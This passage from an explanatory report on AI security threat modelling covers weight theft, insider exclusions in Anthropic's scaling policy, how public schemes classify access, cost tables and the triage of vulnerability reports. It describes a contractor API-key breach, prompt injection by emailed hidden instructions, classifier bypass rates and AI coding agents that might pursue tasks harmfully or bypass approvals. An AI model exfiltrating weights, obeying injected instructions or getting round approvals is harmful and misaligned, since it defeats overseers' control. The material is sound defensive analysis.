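The same report describes an April incident that may be the one involving the Discord group and Claude Mythos Preview. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic says nobody accessed the weights. If so, being able to run one of its most closely guarded models for two weeks did not let them copy it.

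Shortly before the December report, the companies had commented on their security for a *Financial Times* article on spying. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic said it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. Neither statement gives a security level, so they don't settle whether the later report was right.

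### The cost to research

Researchers could reasonably object that strict isolation would slow their work. Under the draft standard, a researcher investigating a strange result would have to write a program, wait for colleagues to test and sign it, and repeat the process if it didn't answer her question. She couldn't open the weights and experiment directly. A developer that accepted these delays might fall behind less strict competitors. Among RAND's specialists, the most controversial measures for SL4 and SL5 were those that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

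Much of this burden depends on how many researchers need the file itself. The kind of copy-resistant interface that RAND recommends could let a researcher run the model, fine-tune it and look at selected activations. Someone has to build and maintain the interface, and some experiments won't fit it. But a developer could keep the strictest rules for those few experiments and for its most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach by allowing quick experiments, including ones that AI models design, in confined areas outside the enclaves.

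A developer can also postpone some of the delays by preparing the buildings, chips and staff early and imposing the restrictions only once a model is dangerous enough to justify them. It would be paying for some protection it might never use. Starting the preparations only when that model exists would be cheaper, but the model might then go years without adequate protection.

This answer works less well for training spread across several sites. The draft standard doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so the sites would have to exchange large updates on drives. A drive that carries 1 TB a day moves as much data as a 93 Mbit/s connection, but it allows only one exchange a day, while ordinary distributed training may need one every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with daily exchanges, but they call the idea speculative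 and ask for better ones. Without a better idea, a developer would have to fit each training run into a single site or accept weaker protection for the weights.

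## Writing model access into a threat model as a privilege

Even if a developer keeps the weights in one guarded building, its threat model can omit people and AI agents that have some power over the model. The threat model should state what a contractor with a test account, a cloud provider's administrator and an AI agent that releases software can each already do. Several public schemes offer categories for describing such access, though none was designed for exactly this purpose.

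### How public schemes describe access

MITRE's ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a particular stage, and one of these goals is access to a model. One way to achieve it is "Full AI Model Access", defined as complete knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters. The name is misleading because the definition covers reading the weights but not changing them. Under this definition, the invented developer's backup operator would have full access, but its release account, which can only upload weights, would not.

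ATLAS treats privilege escalation as a separate tactic. MITRE's examples include root access and accounts with permission to perform a specific function. The second could describe someone who moves from running a model to copying it, but none of the examples mentions a model. An analyst working through the tactics could therefore record that an intruder reached the model without recording what new powers this gave them. *Full AI Model Access*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, repeats the ATLAS definition but does not yet list the files or other objects that would connect the attack to a defence.

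NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker controls. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or forecast): control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the model's inputs, and the ability to send queries. NIST grades knowledge separately, from black-box (little or none) through grey-box to white-box (complete). In these terms, the backup operator has knowledge and the release account has control. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, also lists misuse among attackers' goals in his slides, meaning getting around the owner's restrictions on how a generative AI system is used. A paying customer can attempt this without gaining any new access.

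NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Its own list therefore excludes stolen cloud credentials, Ray's open dashboard and bit-flipping attacks on graphics memory, although an intruder might use any of these to get control of a model. A team that used only NIST's list would miss this early stage of an attack.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its "Privileges Required" field records what an attacker must hold before exploiting a flaw, which is close to P, the set of powers held before the attack. CERT/CC's *Privileges Required* defines three values:

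- "None" means that the attacker needs no authorisation.
- "Low" means basic powers, typically over one ordinary user's own settings and resources, or access only to resources that aren't sensitive.
- "High" means significant control over the vulnerable system, such as an administrator's, with full access to its settings and files.

The backup operator doesn't fit any of these values. He can read the developer's most sensitive file, which is more access than "Low" covers, but he has none of the control that "High" requires.

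Accounts that can run a model are also hard to classify. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* says that an account attackers can set up for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege. An ordinary API key would therefore be "None", while an account that the developer grants only after vetting would probably be "Low". But vetted accounts can differ greatly in what they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals and reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the public safeguards, Anthropic's system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the tier for defensive work, it blocked 46 and the model completed four. Under the tier for authorised attack testing, it blocked none and the model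 completed 34. CVSS would probably give both vetted accounts the same value, although a thief with the second could complete more than eight times as many of these attacks.

CVSS is more helpful for assessing damage. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists separate fields in CVSS version 4 for harm to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent" systems. At the invented company, the model's server could be the vulnerable system, and the document index and email tool the subsequent ones. Scoring the harm separately makes it harder to overlook a flaw that barely affects the model but lets an intruder read contracts.

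### Insiders in Anthropic's safety policy

A threat model must also specify which of an organisation's own people it covers. In May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded some staff who could reach the weights from its security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. The standard, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered criminals, corporate spies and "internal employees", but a footnote put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope.

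Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covered anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access to them. A basic insider had neither, so even a brilliant hacker on the sales team would count as basic without one of these forms of access. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

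The policy also excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten very capable non-state groups. The stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes some sense for a state that already has weapons scientists, but it is a poor reason to exclude a disgruntled engineer working alone, who might gain a great deal from the model. The footnote gives no separate reason for excluding such a person, though the difficulty of stopping someone with legitimate access may have been a factor.

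Calling these insiders "out of scope" meant that the standard didn't promise to stop them, but Anthropic still planned controls on them. In October 2024, it said it intended to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, and to require a hardware security key, a stated justification and a colleague's approval each time.

It was also unclear who counted as an insider. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the word naturally means people who work at Anthropic, and that it would be unreasonable to include employees of Amazon or Google, whose clouds Anthropic uses. On that reading, the footnote didn't exclude a cloud provider's administrator. If "insider" did cover everyone with persistent access at any partner, the exclusion was much larger than most readers would have guessed. A threat model can avoid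 this dispute by naming the organisations whose staff it counts as insiders.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendation is far stricter than the 2025 standard. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, would not become significantly more able to cause catastrophic harm. The argument has to account for unauthorised changes to models and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products.

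Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plan at this threshold includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by a security blogger, Anthropic still did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders.

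Because the 2025 definition depended on access, Anthropic could shrink the excluded group by removing access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was reducing the number of human and automated accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. An engineer who loses access this way is no more trustworthy than before, but becomes a basic insider, whom the 2025 standard did cover.

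Laws may use different definitions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and separately addresses laws, such as California's SB 53, that set specific thresholds for this or similar terms. A team can prepare for this by recording whether each person can run, copy or alter a model, then comparing that record with each law's wording. The comparison would be much harder if the record had only a single entry for "unauthorised access".

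### The procedure

The following steps turn these ideas into a threat model.

1. List the assets. The company's include its documents, conversations and system prompt, and the ability to send email in its name. The developer's include the weights, any version without trained-in refusals, its training methods and its customers' requests.
2. List everyone and everything that holds each of the five kinds of access: inference, configuration, weight-read, weight-write and runtime.
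3. For each plausible attacker, write down the powers they would start with (P).
4. Mark the controls that would still work against someone with those powers.
5. Estimate the yearly loss, r × L, where r is the chance that the attacker succeeds in a year and L is the damage they could do despite those controls.
6. Choose the control with the largest value of r × s × L − c, where s is the share of the loss it prevents and c is its yearly cost.
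7. Test that control by giving a tester the attacker's starting powers and nothing more.

Teams are likely to miss some holders in step 2, such as vendors and co-tenants. Vendors include the cloud provider, the firm that labels training data and the publisher of an open model. Co-tenants are other customers whose programs run on the same hardware. The company has no co-tenants because it owns its servers, but the developer may have some wherever it rents processors.

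The organisation's own AI agents also belong on the list. nccdavid recommends treating language models as potential threat actors and denying them any asset that the organisation wouldn't give to an attacker. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. An agent could do damage because an outsider tricked it or because it pursued its task in a harmful way. It starts with the same powers either way, so one row can cover both cases, though one may be more likely than the other.

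The P and Q test is for deciding whether a reported flaw gives an attacker anything new. Someone who misuses a power they already hold gains nothing under this test, but can still do great harm. A threat model also has to cover the damage someone could do with P alone, so the tables below include insiders who exploit no flaw.

### The procedure applied to the two deployments

All the probabilities, losses and costs in these tables are invented. The first table assumes that the company's assistant reads documents through one service account that can open all 2 million.

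| Attacker at the company | Starting powers | Controls that still work | Yearly loss (r × L) | Best control, its yearly saving and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with one employee's session | Inference, through an assistant that can read every document | Network rules, logs | 4% × $3m = $120,000 | Check each employee's own permissions: saves 80% ($96,000), costs $50,000 |
| Stranger who emails hidden instructions | Can add text to a request | Network rules, logs | 10% × $400,000 = $40,000 | Approve email to new outside addresses: saves 75% ($30,000), costs $10,000 |
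| Administrator of the model's server | Weight-write and runtime | Logs on another machine | 0.5% × $3m = $15,000 | Move document search to a server with different administrators: saves 60% ($9,000), costs $15,000 |
| Hijacker of the model publisher's account | Weight-write, before the company downloads the file | Network rules, logs | 0.5% × $2m = $10,000 | Test new versions in isolation: saves 40% ($4,000), costs $2,000 |
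| Anyone who copies the public weights | Weight-read | None needed | $0 | None |

The permission check gives the company the largest net benefit, $46,000 a year. If the company had only $10,000 to spend, it should start with approvals for email, which would save three dollars for every dollar spent. On these figures, moving document search to another server costs more than it saves.

The company can't simply add these savings together. Once the document store checks employees' permissions, a stranger's hidden instructions can no longer reach every document in the company. That lowers the loss in the second row, so email approvals become worth less than $30,000. The company should therefore recalculate the table after choosing each control.

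| Attacker at the developer | Starting powers | Controls that still work | Yearly loss (r × L) | Best control, its yearly saving and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup operator | Weight-read | Logs of who opened the file | 0.2% × $500m = $1m | Hardware limit on outgoing data: saves 60% ($600,000), costs $200,000 |
| Thief with a vetted tester's login | Inference on a restricted model | Rate limits, logs | 10% × $5m = $500,000 | Tie each login to a person and device: saves 70% ($350,000), costs $100,000 |
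| Coding agent that can use the release account | Weight-write | Classifiers, customers' permission checks | 1% × $30m = $300,000 | Require a person's approval that the agent can't bypass: saves 90% ($270,000), costs $60,000 |
| Cloud provider's administrator | Runtime on rented machines | Classifiers, for customers' traffic | 0.05% × $500m = $250,000 | Confidential computing: saves 70% ($175,000), costs $1m |
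| Thief with an ordinary customer's key | Inference on public models | Classifiers, rate limits, logs | 90% × $200,000 = $180,000 | Spending caps by default: saves 80% ($144,000), costs $20,000 |

Read access to the weights is worth nothing at the company, but it accounts for the developer's largest expected loss. The expected loss from a stolen customer key is much smaller, even though that theft is 450 times as likely as the backup operator's.

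Confidential computing seems to be a bad purchase here, but that conclusion is fragile. It would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a successful attack by the cloud administrator were at least

r = c ÷ (s × L) = $1m ÷ (0.7 × $500m) ≈ 0.29%.

That is about six times the estimate in the table, and nobody can estimate such a rare event to within a factor of six. L is also uncertain. If it covers only the developer's lost business, it leaves out the harm a thief might do to other people with the model. With that harm included, L might be $5 billion, and confidential computing would then save $1.75 million a year. A developer should count harm to outsiders and show how its choice changes across a range of values for r and L.

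The company can test the permission check by planting marked documents that an ordinary employee isn't allowed to read. A tester using that employee's session then asks the assistant for them in as many ways as possible. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the company can be about 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time (roughly 3 ÷ 300). The test provides little evidence about cleverer methods that the tester didn't try.

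The developer can test its limit on outgoing data with a fake file the size of its weights. A tester with the backup operator's account would try to send the file out while the developer measures the transfer speed and checks whether anyone notices. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights as a trap for intruders, and a decoy like that could also be used for this test.

### Scoring three reports

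The same approach can sort reports from security researchers. Suppose the two organisations receive these invented reports:

- Report A, to the company: someone with root on the model's server can change activations so that the assistant answers requests it would normally refuse.
- Report B, to the company: any employee who can write instructions for a personal assistant can make those instructions apply to all 5,000 staff.
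- Report C, to the developer: any customer can send a request that runs a program inside the process serving the model.

The table uses the CVSS fields but counts only damage that the attacker couldn't already do.

| Report | Privileges required | New powers (Q \ P) | Added damage to the vulnerable system | Added damage to other systems | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | None | None | None | Close as a security flaw |
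| B | Low | Configuration access for every employee | High | High, because the assistant can read documents and send email | Fix within days |
| C | None, if anyone can open an account | Runtime access | High | High if the process holds keys to other systems | Fix at once |

Report A involves no privilege escalation, because someone with root access can already change the assistant's answers by simpler means. The company should reopen the report if the researcher shows that the same change works from an account with fewer privileges, such as one for a debugging tool meant only to display activations.

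If its author described only what the program can read once it is running, Report C could look like another case in which the attacker already has the access the attack would provide. So whoever handles the report should first ask how an attacker would get into the process.

### The cost of dismissing or escalating everything

Dismissing every report that requires internal access could save an organisation time and would be right for A, but it would miss the risk in B, where an employee who controls one assistant doesn't already control everyone else's. Rating every such report as critical would catch B, but the organisation would also rush to fix A, even though the fix wouldn't hinder an attacker who already has root.

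Suppose a company receives 100 such reports a year and 20 describe a real gain for an attacker. Leaving a real flaw open costs $50,000 on average, and an urgent fix costs $20,000. Assessing a report costs $1,000, but the assessor misses 10% of the real flaws and wrongly escalates 10% of the other reports.

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Dismiss every report | 20 × $50,000 = $1,000,000 |
| Treat every report as critical | 100 × $20,000 = $2,000,000 |
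| Assess each report | $100,000 for assessments + $520,000 for 26 urgent fixes + $100,000 for two missed flaws = $720,000 |

Assessing each report is the better choice with these figures, but it wouldn't be if only two of the 100 reports were real. Dismissing them all would then cost $100,000, as much as the assessments alone. The reply that an intruder with internal access has already won is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb where real exceptions are rare and do little damage, but not where missing a single report could lead to the theft of a valuable model.

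Automated searches make it even less practical to treat everything as critical. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Spending just one hour assessing each would take ten people about a year. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and its partners found at least 134,500 vulnerabilities in a few months of 2026, and that more than 33,000 of these were critical or high severity. Severity ratings set aside about three-quarters of the findings, but defenders still need some way to decide which of the remaining 33,000 to fix first.

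### When to assume that the attacker has full access

Researchers often assume an attacker with far more access than most real attackers have. This assumption can be useful for testing a defence, even when it would be a poor basis for ranking threats. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible defences.

Let q(A) be the highest success rate that an attacker with the set of powers A could achieve against a defence. If B contains every power in A, then

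q(A) ≤ q(B),

because the stronger attacker can always leave the extra powers unused. A defence that limits attackers with full access to 2% success therefore limits weaker ones to 2% or less. A 2% success rate among ordinary customers doesn't put any limit on what a thief with the weights could achieve.

No test can measure q exactly, because the testers may miss the best attack, but full access helps them get closer. A tester who can see the weights can calculate which changes to an input would have the most effect, while one who can only send queries has to find them by trial and error. A few weeks of testing with full access can therefore roughly substitute for years of attempts by outsiders. NIST notes that researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them. The widely used machine-learning algorithms also lack security proofs like those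 in modern cryptography.

Keeping the weights secret may not protect a weak defence for long. According to NIST, recent methods can fool some classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries and no knowledge of their internals. A gateway that allowed 200 requests a day would delay such an attacker by at most five days.

A tester with full access shouldn't be able to switch off the control under test. To evaluate a developer's classifier, for example, a tester could have its weights, its threshold and unlimited attempts, but not the setting that disables it, because using that setting wouldn't reveal any weakness in the classifier. If the developer claims that a model's refusals will survive retraining, the tester does need to alter a copy of the weights, because a thief could do so. Full access is unsuitable for testing rate limits and identity checks because it would remove them.

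Anthropic's 2025 policy set different assumptions about attackers' access for different tests. To find out what attackers could do with a model, Anthropic assumed that someone might steal the weights, and tested versions without safety training. To test its deployed safeguards, it called for testers to represent attackers with "realistic access levels and resources". It added that these tests might be impossible to pass if the developer released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

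Results from full-access tests don't show how often real attacks will succeed. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not on the optimisation methods common in research. Suppose that one attacker in 500 has the weights and beats a defence 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate would be

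0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.05 ≈ 5.2%.

A developer could reasonably use 5.2% when setting this year's security budget, but it should use 90% when deciding whether to publish the weights, because publication would make them available to every attacker.
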